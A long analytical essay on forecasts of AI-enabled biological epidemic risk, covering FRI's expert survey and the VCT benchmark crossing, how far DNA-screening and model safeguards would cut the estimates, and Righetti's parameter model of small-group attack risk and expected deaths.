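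The human score that AI had to overtake does not seem to have existed yet when the forecasters answered in the winter of 2024–25. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant, awarded in March 2025, for a study of how a group of experts performs on the VCT. According to FRI's abstract, its researchers made the comparison in response to the survey's findings. A forecaster who expected the best team to get 80% would therefore have predicted a late date even with a perfect understanding of AI.

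It also isn't entirely clear how narrowly o3 passed. FRI reports that o3 could match the top team by April 2025, but Hindustan Times describes scores of 55% to 61% as on a par with teams of top virologists, and a team at that level would have been well ahead of o3's 43.8%. Perhaps the teams answered a selection of questions on which o3 did better than it did overall, or perhaps the newspaper was using "on a par" loosely. The disagreement mainly affects when AI met FRI's condition, because even on the newspaper's account, AI had matched the teams by May 2026, close to the date the scenario assumed.

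### A threshold expected after 2030

The median respondent thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, and most experts expected the capabilities in FRI's scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040. If o3 matched the team by April 2025, the median forecast was wrong by at least five years. FRI thinks LLMs have probably met a second of its conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. FRI describes both the experts and the superforecasters as expecting these capabilities to take until about 2030.

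Since the crossing came so soon after the survey, the forecasters' main mistake can't have been about the speed of future progress. They must have misjudged how good AI already was, how well a team of virologists would do, or both. Misjudging AI would have been easy, because SecureBio didn't publish its scores until April 2025 and working virologists had little experience of using AI themselves. When SecureBio surveyed some of the people who had taken the test, all said they weren't using LLMs in their work, though almost all expected that an LLM that performed as well as they did would make them much more productive.

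This mistake makes the 0.3% baseline less reliable as an estimate of today's risk. A forecaster who expected AI to reach the threshold in the 2030s gave a number for 2028 that mostly describes a world in which AI had not yet reached it. AI has since reached it, so the 0.3% from the winter of 2024–25 isn't automatically correct for today, even if the 1.5% is wrong.

The mistake also affects how to read the 1.5%. People who thought that no AI would beat the best virologists until the 2030s probably imagined a 2030s system when FRI told them to assume that an AI had done so. They may have pictured an AI that could plan a long project, notice its own errors and guide a beginner through months of work. The model that matched the team was o3, and it did not need to do any of those things to match them.

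### The case for saying that the risk is now 1.5%

Conditional estimates are meant to commit forecasters in advance. Someone who says the risk will be 1.5% if AI passes a test should say it is 1.5% once AI passes. People can always find reasons afterwards why a test didn't matter, but if they do so every time, they can never learn from one. That is a strong reason to take seriously the inference that the forecasters' conditional estimate is now their estimate of the risk. Anyone who rejects it should be able to say what the forecasters have learned besides the fact that AI passed.

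According to FRI, LLMs matched the team almost a year before the scenario required, and later models have scored well above o3. LLMs also do well on tests other than the VCT. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, where experts average 79%, and that o4-mini scored 34% on the harder BioLP-bench, where experts average 38%. On a test of the conceptual knowledge behind weapons of mass destruction, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for experts.

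Troubleshooting help from AI could plausibly lead to more epidemics. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who co-wrote the FRI study, told TIME that safety experts have long regarded troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorist groups that want a biological weapon. According to an article in AI Frontiers, a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had the relevant skills, and none of them has wanted to start a pandemic. AI Frontiers argues that if LLMs offer the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the probability of a deliberate release grows "by orders of magnitude".

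Going from a few hundred people to hundreds of millions is about a millionfold increase, but the median expert's estimate rose only fivefold. The experts evidently thought that almost none of the additional people would try to cause an epidemic, or that almost all who tried would fail for reasons that advice could not fix. The risk of attacks could still have risen more than fivefold, because the baseline probably includes laboratory accidents. Suppose that accidents make up half of the 0.3% baseline and that AI leaves them unchanged. For the total to reach 1.5%, the risk from attacks would have to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%.

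A common objection is that a beginner wouldn't know enough to ask questions as detailed as the VCT's. SecureBio partly agrees, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the AI systems themselves can get a beginner to the point of being stuck, and that the VCT specifically covers the problems people get stuck on without an experienced colleague. This reply seems right, but it assumes that the beginner notices that something has gone wrong and can describe it accurately, whereas the test provides that description.

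### What a conditional estimate leaves out

The main difficulty with the inference is that a conditional estimate doesn't measure causal effect. An early pass would imply fast AI progress in general, and the 1.5% may largely reflect that progress. The figure could also understate the effect of troubleshooting skill if forecasters expected the same progress to improve defences.

The imaginary forecaster from the discussion of baselines shows how much this can matter. She gave AI a 10% chance of reaching the capability, and put the risk at 1.5% if it did and about 0.17% if it did not. Suppose she believes that the danger comes from fast AI progress in general, and that AI will pass the test if and only if progress is fast. In her view, troubleshooting skill adds nothing to the risk and is only a sign that progress is fast. Her conditional estimate is still five times her baseline of 0.3%.

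Now suppose AI passes, and she also learns that the test was easier than she had thought, so that AI would have had an even chance of passing it in the slow world too. Passing is then much weaker evidence of fast progress. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is in the fast world becomes

0.10 × 1 ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

Her new estimate of the risk is 18% of 1.5% plus 82% of 0.17%, or about 0.4%, which is roughly a third higher than before. This is consistent with her earlier forecast, because she said her estimate would be 1.5% if she learned that AI had passed the test as she understood it, and she has since found out that she misunderstood the test.

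If she had instead thought troubleshooting skill itself was the danger, it wouldn't matter how easily AI acquired it, and her estimate should now be 1.5%. Real forecasters presumably held some mixture of the two views. FRI's summaries do not separate them, and a single conditional question could not have. FRI would have had to ask forecasters to estimate the risk in two worlds with equally fast AI progress, only one of which had an LLM that matched the virologists.

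AI developments since the survey give some support to each reading. The low scores of individual virologists suggest that the test was easier to beat than respondents had supposed, which favours a small update. But the best VCT score then rose from 43.8% to around 60% in roughly a year, which gives some support to forecasters who took the crossing as a sign of fast progress. SecureBio's findings on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, are also mixed. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that agents can increasingly do biosecurity-relevant tasks both on a computer and in wet-lab experiments. In another SecureBio test, agents used AI protein design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a project with many steps.

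### Advice and practical help

The forecasters may also have overestimated what the test measures. A VCT score measures whether a model gives good advice about a problem that an expert has already described. Causing an epidemic would require someone to carry out the advice by hand, many times in a row. SecureBio itself says the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, since all its techniques are standard methods that laboratories use daily for beneficial research.

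Even on a written test, people don't get the full benefit of a model. Hindustan Times reports that biology novices who took the VCT with LLMs scored 28%, in a study that the AI company Scale AI published in February 2026. The latest models alone score about twice that. The comparison is not exact, because the novices may have had older models, but they seem to have often failed to get the best answer out of the model or to recognise it when they saw it. They still did better than virologists, who averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. If the virologists' score reflects the skill needed to work with viruses, the novices' result is alarming. But it may equally be a reason to doubt that the test measures that skill, because few people would expect a novice with a chatbot to do better in a laboratory than a virologist with six years' experience.

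The laboratory evidence so far casts doubt on how well benchmark scores predict real-world risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with physical tasks and concludes that there is a gap between computer-based benchmarks and real-world usefulness. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio, call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk, and made answering it one of their priorities for 2026. SecureBio built the VCT and still could not make that conversion a year after publishing it, so FRI's respondents probably could not have made it reliably in the winter before publication.

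Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025, partly because of results like those on the VCT. Some forecasters may have already allowed for this in their 1.5% estimates. Those who did not would have a reason to lower theirs now, because the public would have less access to the ability that worried them.

### A survey after the crossing

Parry and colleagues' survey, which began no earlier than August 2025, offers a partial check on this. By then SecureBio's results had been public for four months and TIME had run its headline. If forecasters generally accepted that AI had matched expert virologists and that this had raised the risk to 1.5%, their median estimate should have been near 1.5%, but it was again 0.3%.

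Parry and colleagues asked about a slightly broader event, which should if anything have raised the median. Three-quarters of the respondents gave 1% or less, so the median was not low merely because opinion had split into two groups of similar size, one at 1.5% and the other near zero.

But the later respondents were different people, so there could be other explanations. If they were less worried to begin with and would have said 0.06% in the winter, a fivefold increase would also have brought them to 0.3%. That would be quite a coincidence, though not impossible when individual answers vary this much. Some of the superforecasters may not have known about the VCT result, although the biosecurity experts very likely did. Respondents may also have known about it and reacted less than they should have, since a survey shows only what people believe.

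Their answers to other questions suggest that many of them were waiting for physical evidence. When Parry and colleagues asked them to assume that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs, compared with 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. When the assumed success rate with LLMs was 50%, it rose to 1.3%. So these forecasters thought AI could multiply the risk about fourfold, but they don't seem to have regarded its performance on written tests up to that summer as showing that it had.

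Surveying the original 46 experts again would reveal more about what they meant than any comparison between different groups. If their median has moved close to 1.5%, they meant roughly what TIME took them to mean. If it has stayed near 0.3%, either they meant the condition to represent more than a test score or they have since changed their minds about what the test measures, and FRI would need to ask them which. FRI told TIME in July 2025 that it planned to re-survey the same experts, which would take months.

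## How much safeguards would lower the estimates

In its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how far safeguards would lower the risk if AI could guide untrained people through difficult laboratory work. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, but at 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline, if two sets of safeguards were also in place. By November 2026, governments had only partly adopted these safeguards, and no major economy required developers to keep the weights of their most capable models private.

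### What respondents had to assume

FRI asked respondents to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and if it had enabled 50%. Respondents then said how their estimates would change with safeguards in place.

One set of safeguards would require frontier AI models, the most capable at the time, to be proprietary, with closed weights and protection against jailbreaking. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. If the weights are closed, people can use the model only through a service its developer controls, so the developer can block requests and watch for misuse. Jailbreaking means getting a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse.

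The other set was nucleic acid synthesis screening. Major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to check both their customers and their orders.

The full question assumed considerably more than the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter descriptions suggest. The key findings in the institute's post mention anti-jailbreaking measures and a legal requirement to screen, but not closed weights, and the institute's abstract refers only to "LLM safeguards". Someone who read only those would conclude that better-protected chatbots and a screening law would be enough to lower the risk to 0.4%.

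### What the safeguards remove

In the 50% scenario, AI raises the estimated annual risk from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards lower it to 0.4%. They remove about nine-tenths of the increase, leaving the risk a third above baseline. If each figure held for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards, 4% with them, and 3% at baseline.

"Nine-tenths" probably overstates how much of AI's effect the safeguards cancel, because screening would also stop some attackers who had no help from AI. If a forecaster agrees with all three medians but thinks mandatory screening would have lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2% even without the new AI capability, then AI still adds 0.2 points with the safeguards in place, and they cancel about 79% of its effect. The risk of an attack may also stay proportionally further above its baseline than the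 total risk does. If laboratory accidents make up half the baseline, and neither AI nor the safeguards affect them, the risk of a deliberate epidemic rises by two-thirds, from 0.15% at baseline to 0.25% with AI and the safeguards.

The text of FRI's summaries gives the reduced figure only for the experts' estimate in the 50% scenario with both sets of safeguards in place. FRI reports that the two sets together also brought the experts' estimate close to baseline in the 10% scenario, and that superforecasters expected a substantial reduction too. The text does not give the effect of either set alone, which a government able to adopt only one would most need to know.

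Someone who shares the experts' medians and thinks neither set would increase the risk must put the risk with only one set between 0.4% and 1.25%. With both sets, about a tenth of the added risk remains. If the two were equally effective and worked independently, each alone would leave about a third of the added risk, since a third of a third is roughly a tenth, and the risk with one set would be about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because respondents may have thought one set was much more effective than the other.

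Righetti's model can be used to estimate how effective safeguards would have to be in something like the 10% scenario. He estimates that the annual risk from small-group attacks would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, before any new safeguards, if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza virus and also helped them plan an attack. To bring the risk back to 0.15%, safeguards would have to prevent about six in seven of the epidemics that would otherwise occur. His reviewers' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, so safeguards would have to prevent five in six. By comparison, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in FRI's study means preventing about two in three of all human-caused epidemics, including accidental ones.

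It's also unclear which safeguards respondents had in mind when they gave the 1.25%. When FRI ran its survey, many DNA suppliers already screened voluntarily, and the leading developers already trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. If respondents assumed that these measures would continue, the fall to 0.4% is their estimate of the benefit of making them mandatory. If they imagined no safeguards at all, the fall also includes the benefit of existing measures, and new laws would lower the risk by less than that.

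### Screening in late 2026

The United States has adopted part of the screening that FRI described. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes a policy on synthetic DNA and RNA that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

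The policy replaces a framework from 2024. ASPR, the US government's office for health emergencies, explains in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the earlier framework also made federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. But it relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied, whereas NIST will now test suppliers and screening software. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, in time for the year FRI asked about.

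Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover private buyers, so companies, individuals and privately funded laboratories can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that serve both covered and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to accept the cost. Jason Gammack, whose company is a supplier that screens, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order, and that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Protection therefore may not rise in proportion to the share of suppliers that screen.

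*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises interviews by *Science* with researchers who welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but had doubts about it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers newly sold benchtop DNA synthesisers but not those already in laboratories, and that it applies only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding.

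Congress could extend the rules to private buyers. Bills are pending in both chambers, and the industry wants a law. An *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for all US suppliers to screen, and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in the session that begins in January 2027 and to give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, binding rules for private buyers might not arrive until early 2028, after FRI's forecast year has begun.

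FRI's question referred to "major economies", so a US law alone would not satisfy it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology legislation. Australia was further behind in May 2026. Its import permits did not require foreign suppliers to screen, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), though several of the largest suppliers already screened voluntarily. Hopkins thinks foreign companies may adopt US standards to keep access to the US market. That seems plausible, but for now the incentive applies only to sales to federally funded buyers.

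Even campaigners for screening expect it to take longer than FRI's scenario allowed. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which works on the problem full-time. By 2030, two years after FRI's forecast year, the organisation wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. FRI's question assumed that companies would have to screen but, as summarised, did not specify how well. Gammack expects AI-designed sequences to make conventional screening less effective, so a respondent who assumed today's software would work as well in 2028 may have been too optimistic.

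### Model safeguards and open weights

Leading developers tightened their precautions in 2025 and already take many of the kinds of measures against jailbreaking that FRI assumed, though perhaps not as strictly. Righetti lists several methods that could substantially reduce the risk while keeping the benefits of AI for research. Classifiers are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Data filtering removes hazardous material before training, and structured access limits who can use which abilities. But Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary, so a developer under commercial pressure could weaken them.

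The assumption that model weights are closed is the furthest from being met. Several companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best closed ones, and no major economy forbids it. A developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that runs on someone else's computer, or recall the weights once people have copied them. A government ban on open weights in 2027 would keep future models off the internet but wouldn't remove those already there, so it is too late to meet FRI's condition for open models at today's level of ability.

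FRI's wording could be read as covering only *frontier* models, which would exclude an open model several months behind. That reading makes the condition much easier to meet, but the safeguard would then protect much less. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide half of non-experts through synthesising influenza virus, and an open model can do the same nine months later. The open model is as dangerous as the closed one was, even if closed models have since improved. For the safeguard to work until the end of 2028, the rule would have to cover every model with the dangerous ability, however far it trailed the leader.

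Without such a rule, safeguards on closed models mainly delay the risk. Nine months could be valuable if governments used them to extend screening or prepare vaccines. Technical protections for open models may also improve, and Righetti mentions that several are emerging. But FRI grouped closed weights with protection against jailbreaking, so its published results can't show how much protection against jailbreaking would achieve alone. It would presumably achieve much less once a comparable open model was available.

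The illustration in which each set of safeguards alone leaves about a third of the added risk shows how the 0.4% could change. If open models made the model safeguards useless by 2028 but all major economies required screening, the risk would be about 0.6%. If screening had only half the effect of a full requirement, the risk would be about 0.9%, more than twice FRI's figure. Screening matters more when model safeguards fail because it doesn't depend on which model a buyer has used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) puts supply-chain controls among "societal safeguards", which operate outside the AI model.

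These figures all assume that AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It has not been shown to do so, so the figures are not forecasts for 2028 as things now stand. In a laboratory trial, AI helped novices less than forecasters had expected, and most of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed then slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. The 0.4% is best read as the risk the median expert thought a strong response could achieve against a much more capable AI. It is not evidence that existing safeguards would achieve the same.

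FRI's question was also limited to LLMs and left out specialised biological design tools. At a Federation of American Scientists (2026) workshop, some participants worried most about LLMs that help a wider range of people, and others about design tools that could make sophisticated actors more dangerous. A letter to Australia's agriculture minister, reported by EIN Presswire, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. If such tools raise the risk by 2028, safeguards on LLMs will do little to reduce it.

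### Whether people overrate a remedy they are asked about

FRI named two safeguards and asked how much they would help, which may have led respondents to overrate them. People asked to suppose that governments require screening will naturally imagine screening that works, and are less likely to think of badly funded inspectors or a country that delays. Respondents may also have been drawn back toward their original estimates. Someone who answered 0.3% at the start and 1.25% after hearing about the danger might have chosen 0.4% after hearing about the safeguards because it seemed sensible to end up near their first answer.

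Righetti's warnings about small probabilities support this objection. He notes that people struggle to distinguish very low probabilities when there is little past data, and that psychological biases can distort their judgements. Few people could explain why a risk should be 0.4% rather than 0.3% or 0.6%. The experts' answers may therefore mean little more than that they think the safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

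Unlike Righetti's reviewers, FRI's respondents did not see a researcher's estimates before giving their own, so any anchoring was to their own earlier answers. The experts also had a good reason to expect a large effect, since an attacker who depends on AI for skill and on a supplier for DNA can be stopped at either point. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the same two points, calling model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis "critical choke points", though it also says that no single measure is enough. This agreement suggests that the remedies are well chosen, but it is not evidence that they would remove nine-tenths of the added risk.

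The same bias could have raised the 1.25%. People asked to imagine a specific danger may overrate it, just as they overrate a specific remedy. If so, AI would add less risk than the experts said, and the safeguards would have less to remove. FRI could test for both effects by randomly assigning different remedies to different groups, including one that specialists consider nearly useless. If that remedy also brought the median most of the way back to baseline, the 0.4% would be very weak evidence about the effect of screening or closed weights.

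## The reasoning behind low and high estimates

Most estimates of this risk depend, explicitly or implicitly, on how many people try to cause an epidemic each year, what fraction of them manage to make and release a pathogen, and how many people the resulting outbreaks kill. Forecasters with low estimates think that few people will try and nearly all of them will fail. Those with higher estimates think this has been true so far mainly because few people had the necessary skill, and that AI is making that skill more common.

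The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summarised its 2025 study without giving respondents' reasons, but two other sources contain related reasoning. In the XPT, FRI's 2022 tournament, teams wrote down arguments for lower and higher forecasts about bioweapons, although some members contributed little. Righetti, whose report draws on the 2025 survey, published respondents' answers about separate factors in the risk, such as how long an attacker would keep trying. Commentators have added their own arguments, but nobody knows how many forecasters share them.

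### The case for a low estimate

Low estimates start from the historical record. Williams notes that there isn't even a suspected case of a bioweapon killing 100,000 people. Many XPT forecasters thought there were good reasons for this: an attacker can't aim a contagious disease, bioweapons are difficult and expensive to develop, history offers no clear example of an effective one, and anyone who wants to kill people has easier options. One forecaster listed bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons as alternatives and wrote, "I'm struggling to see the incentive for a state to resort to biological weapons".

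Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes a similar argument about terrorists. In it, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. People with the expertise rarely seem to want to build one. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

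Anyone who does try must complete every step, and the respondents to the 2025 survey expected most attackers to give up early. According to Righetti, they thought that of the attackers who put in at least a month of effort, about 35% would still be trying after three months and about 5% after a year. Most would quit before they had spent the time success usually takes. From the experts' median answers, he calculates that about 1% of would-be attackers with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) would synthesise a virus in a laboratory, compared with about 11% of those with a PhD in wet-lab biology. The median expert also thought that only about 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the DNA they needed, even without mandatory screening. If the two obstacles were independent, about one STEM graduate in a thousand would get past both.

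On this view, AI help with one step of an attack does little to make the others easier. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an even chance. The attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes one step certain, the chance doubles, but only to about 6%.

Respondents to FRI's later survey may have reasoned this way. When Parry and colleagues asked them to assume a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success, their median estimate of the risk only about doubled. Another possible explanation is that the risk also included accidents and attacks by trained biologists, which wouldn't change much if novices became more skilled.

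A pathogen may also fail to spread, or kill fewer people than the attacker hoped. The medical advances that led most XPT teams to lower their forecasts for natural disease would also help against many deliberate releases. In the 2025 survey, experts in particular thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the history of natural epidemics would imply. Righetti suggests they may think such a virus is much harder to design on purpose.

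### The case for a higher estimate

The absence of deliberate epidemics over the past 80 years is weaker evidence for a low estimate than it looks. If the annual risk had been 0.3% throughout, the chance of seeing none would be about 79%. At 1.5% a year, it would be about 30%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.6, so someone with good independent reasons for the higher figure could still hold it. Much of the record also comes from a time when the technology was quite different. According to Transformer, scientists have been able to order custom DNA only since the early 2000s. Over 20 years, the chances of seeing no deliberate epidemic are 94% and 74%, so the record for that period barely distinguishes between the two risk figures.

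XPT forecasters also disagreed about what to count. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected attacks, or cases in which a group would probably have used a bioweapon if it could have got one, so they could start from a rate above zero. Some saw motives that the low case leaves out. A state without nuclear weapons might want a biological one as a deterrent, and a few people might want to kill everyone.

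Most teams in the tournament expected technology to make pathogens easier to synthesise or modify, so that more people could make a dangerous one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a stronger version of this argument about AI, in an essay that Transformer quotes. He fears that there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that one of them will eventually kill millions if AI makes it easy. If he is right, the world has been safe largely because few people have both the skill and the intent to kill on that scale, and AI could weaken that protection by supplying the skill.

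Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can also make an attack seem harder than it is. People who succeed at the laboratory work are probably unusually able and persistent, so they have a better than average chance of completing the other steps. Several reviewers of an earlier draft made this point to Righetti, who then raised his estimates of practical success. If AI helps with several steps, the gains also multiply. In the five-step example, making three of the steps certain raises the overall chance of success from about 3% to 25%.

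Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they assume attackers lack tacit knowledge. But the case for high estimates doesn't depend entirely on novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, and the article gives the example of a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI assistance.

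Forecasters also disagree about the last step, how far an outbreak would spread. Several people in the XPT thought dangerous pathogens would be easier to create than to defend against, while others doubted that anyone could easily make one both deadly and contagious enough. In the 2025 survey, answers about whether any known virus design could start an epidemic fell into two clusters. Righetti gave these answers little weight and thinks the question confused a few respondents.

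Even people who argue for taking the danger seriously don't generally claim that a catastrophe is likely in any given year. In a post defending its attention to biology, Anthropic places AI and biological risk among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". People mostly disagree about whether the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred, one in a thousand, or much lower still.

### Righetti's six parameters

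Righetti puts numbers on the whole chain for epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths caused by small groups acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. His model multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with enough money to try
- the share of them who could synthesise a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as obtaining materials without being caught
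- the share of capable people who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for PhDs in wet-lab biology, STEM graduates and everyone else. He then changes some values to represent an AI system that enables another 10% of STEM graduates to synthesise influenza virus and helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Where a table cell has two numbers, the second is for this AI scenario, before any new safeguards.

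| Parameter | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could synthesise a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Could also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
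| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(One row is easy to misread in the original. Righetti's tables label the 67% and 26% as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his text and arithmetic treat them as the share who would succeed.)

At baseline, 20% of 150,000 PhDs could do the laboratory work, and 67% of those could manage the rest, which leaves about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts a year per million capable people, the chance that one of them tries in a given year is about 0.6%. The same calculation gives about 0.16% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else, for a total of about 0.8%. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is about 0.16%. Righetti also ran the model 100,000 times with values drawn from a range for each parameter,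 and the median result was almost the same, 0.15%.

Multiplying the AI scenario's values gives about 1.1% a year, close to his published 1.05%. The number of capable people rises elevenfold in his simulations, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to attack. PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters in the baseline to about a fifth in the AI scenario.

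Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the rate of attempts among people without a biology PhD would double, because more of them would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the same multiplication gives about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. AI's help with planning has no visible effect on the numbers because Righetti assumes it roughly offsets the lower average ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage.

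Righetti's results differ between the full report and the summary on the website of GovAI, the nonprofit that published it. The summary gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damages. The full report gives an increase from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional deaths or about $100 billion in damages. In the full report, Righetti thanks peer reviewers and discusses comments on an earlier draft, so it appears to be the later version and its figures are the better ones to cite. The full report also includes the figures 0.1% and 0.6%, but as its reviewers' medians.

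| Estimate, with 90% range | Righetti | Median of the 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Annual risk, AI scenario | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

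The baseline and AI ranges overlap a good deal in both columns. Someone can be unsure whether the baseline is 0.02% or 1.4% and still be confident that AI would multiply it several times, so the overlap doesn't mean AI might make no difference.

### From a probability to expected deaths

Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the average number of people it would kill. They are an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them such an event kills nobody.

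The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in FRI's 2025 study, or 1.2 percentage points, adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000), because the question covered only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The figure would be that low only if every such epidemic killed barely more than 100,000 people. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million, as in Righetti's model, the same increase would add 30,000 expected deaths a year.

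Severity also explains why Righetti's figure, 12,000 additional deaths a year, is so much larger than 1,200. His probability rises by less, about 0.9 points, but he assumes a deadlier epidemic. He bases the 2.5 million on natural epidemics, and the average depends heavily on how one treats the worst of them. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

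Multiplying Righetti's 0.15% risk by his average of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, nearly twice his figure of 2,000. His figure is lower because it is the median of his simulations, and in most of them the epidemic kills fewer people than the average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. An insurer or government that cares about average losses should use the mean, which would be even higher than 3,750 because the simulated probabilities are also skewed upwards.

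A third scenario in the report adds an AI system that can help discover viruses with epidemic potential. The annual risk rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because Righetti increases the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. A survey that measured only the probability of an epidemic above some fixed size would miss most of that difference.

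### Setting a capability threshold by risk

These choices can determine whether the same test results put an AI system over the threshold at which a developer or regulator would require stronger safeguards. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, so his central estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year comes to $105 billion, just over the $100 billion he gives as OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths a year, or $52 billion, well below the threshold.

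The estimate from FRI's experts could also fall on either side of the $100 billion threshold. Their minimum of 1,200 expected deaths is worth about $10 billion. For an increase of 1.2 points to reach $100 billion, the average epidemic would have to kill about 950,000 people, which is less than half of Righetti's average but nearly ten times the minimum in FRI's question. Anyone who sets a threshold this way needs to settle the average death toll and the value of a life before looking at the test results. Otherwise they could easily choose figures that give the answer they prefer.

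They also need to decide whether the threshold applies to a single epidemic or to the expected annual loss. At $8.75 million a life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $875 billion, so it would meet a $100 billion threshold for a single event however unlikely an attack was. Righetti applies the threshold to the expected annual loss, which depends on the probability of an attack. His 90% range for expected deaths in the AI scenario is equivalent to losses of about $10 billion to $2.7 trillion a year, and a more cautious policy based on the upper end would call for safeguards much earlier than one based on the middle.

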